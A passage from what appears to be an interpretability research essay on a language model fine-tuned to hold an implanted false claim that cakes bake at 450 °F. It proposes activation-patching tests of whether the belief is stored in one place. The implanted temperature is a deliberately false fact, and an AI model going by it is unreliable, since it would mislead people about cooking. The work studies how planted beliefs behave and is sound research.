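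Two arrangements could produce this split. The model might retrieve the same implanted claim in both settings and reject it at a later step in one of them, or it might retrieve a different answer in each setting. To test this for the cake claim, a researcher could copy the claim features' activations from a recipe request, where the model gives 450 °F, into a request to criticise a recipe, where it gives 350 °F. If the model then gave 450 °F, the request for criticism had prevented it from retrieving the claim. If the features had already been active and copying them changed nothing, the researcher would look for a later step that rejects the claim. Xin and colleagues' results make such a step plausible, because their features changed whether the model used what it retrieved without changing what it had stored.

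"Where is the belief stored?" may then be the wrong question, or only part of it. The weights are the same in every setting, but different parts of the weight change can affect the output depending on the prompt. The grafting search is therefore worth running separately for recipes, estimates and criticism. If the same late layers matter each time, it makes sense to speak of one location. Otherwise, it is more useful to ask which cues lead the model to which temperature. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this second outcome, suggesting that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that played the part of belief.
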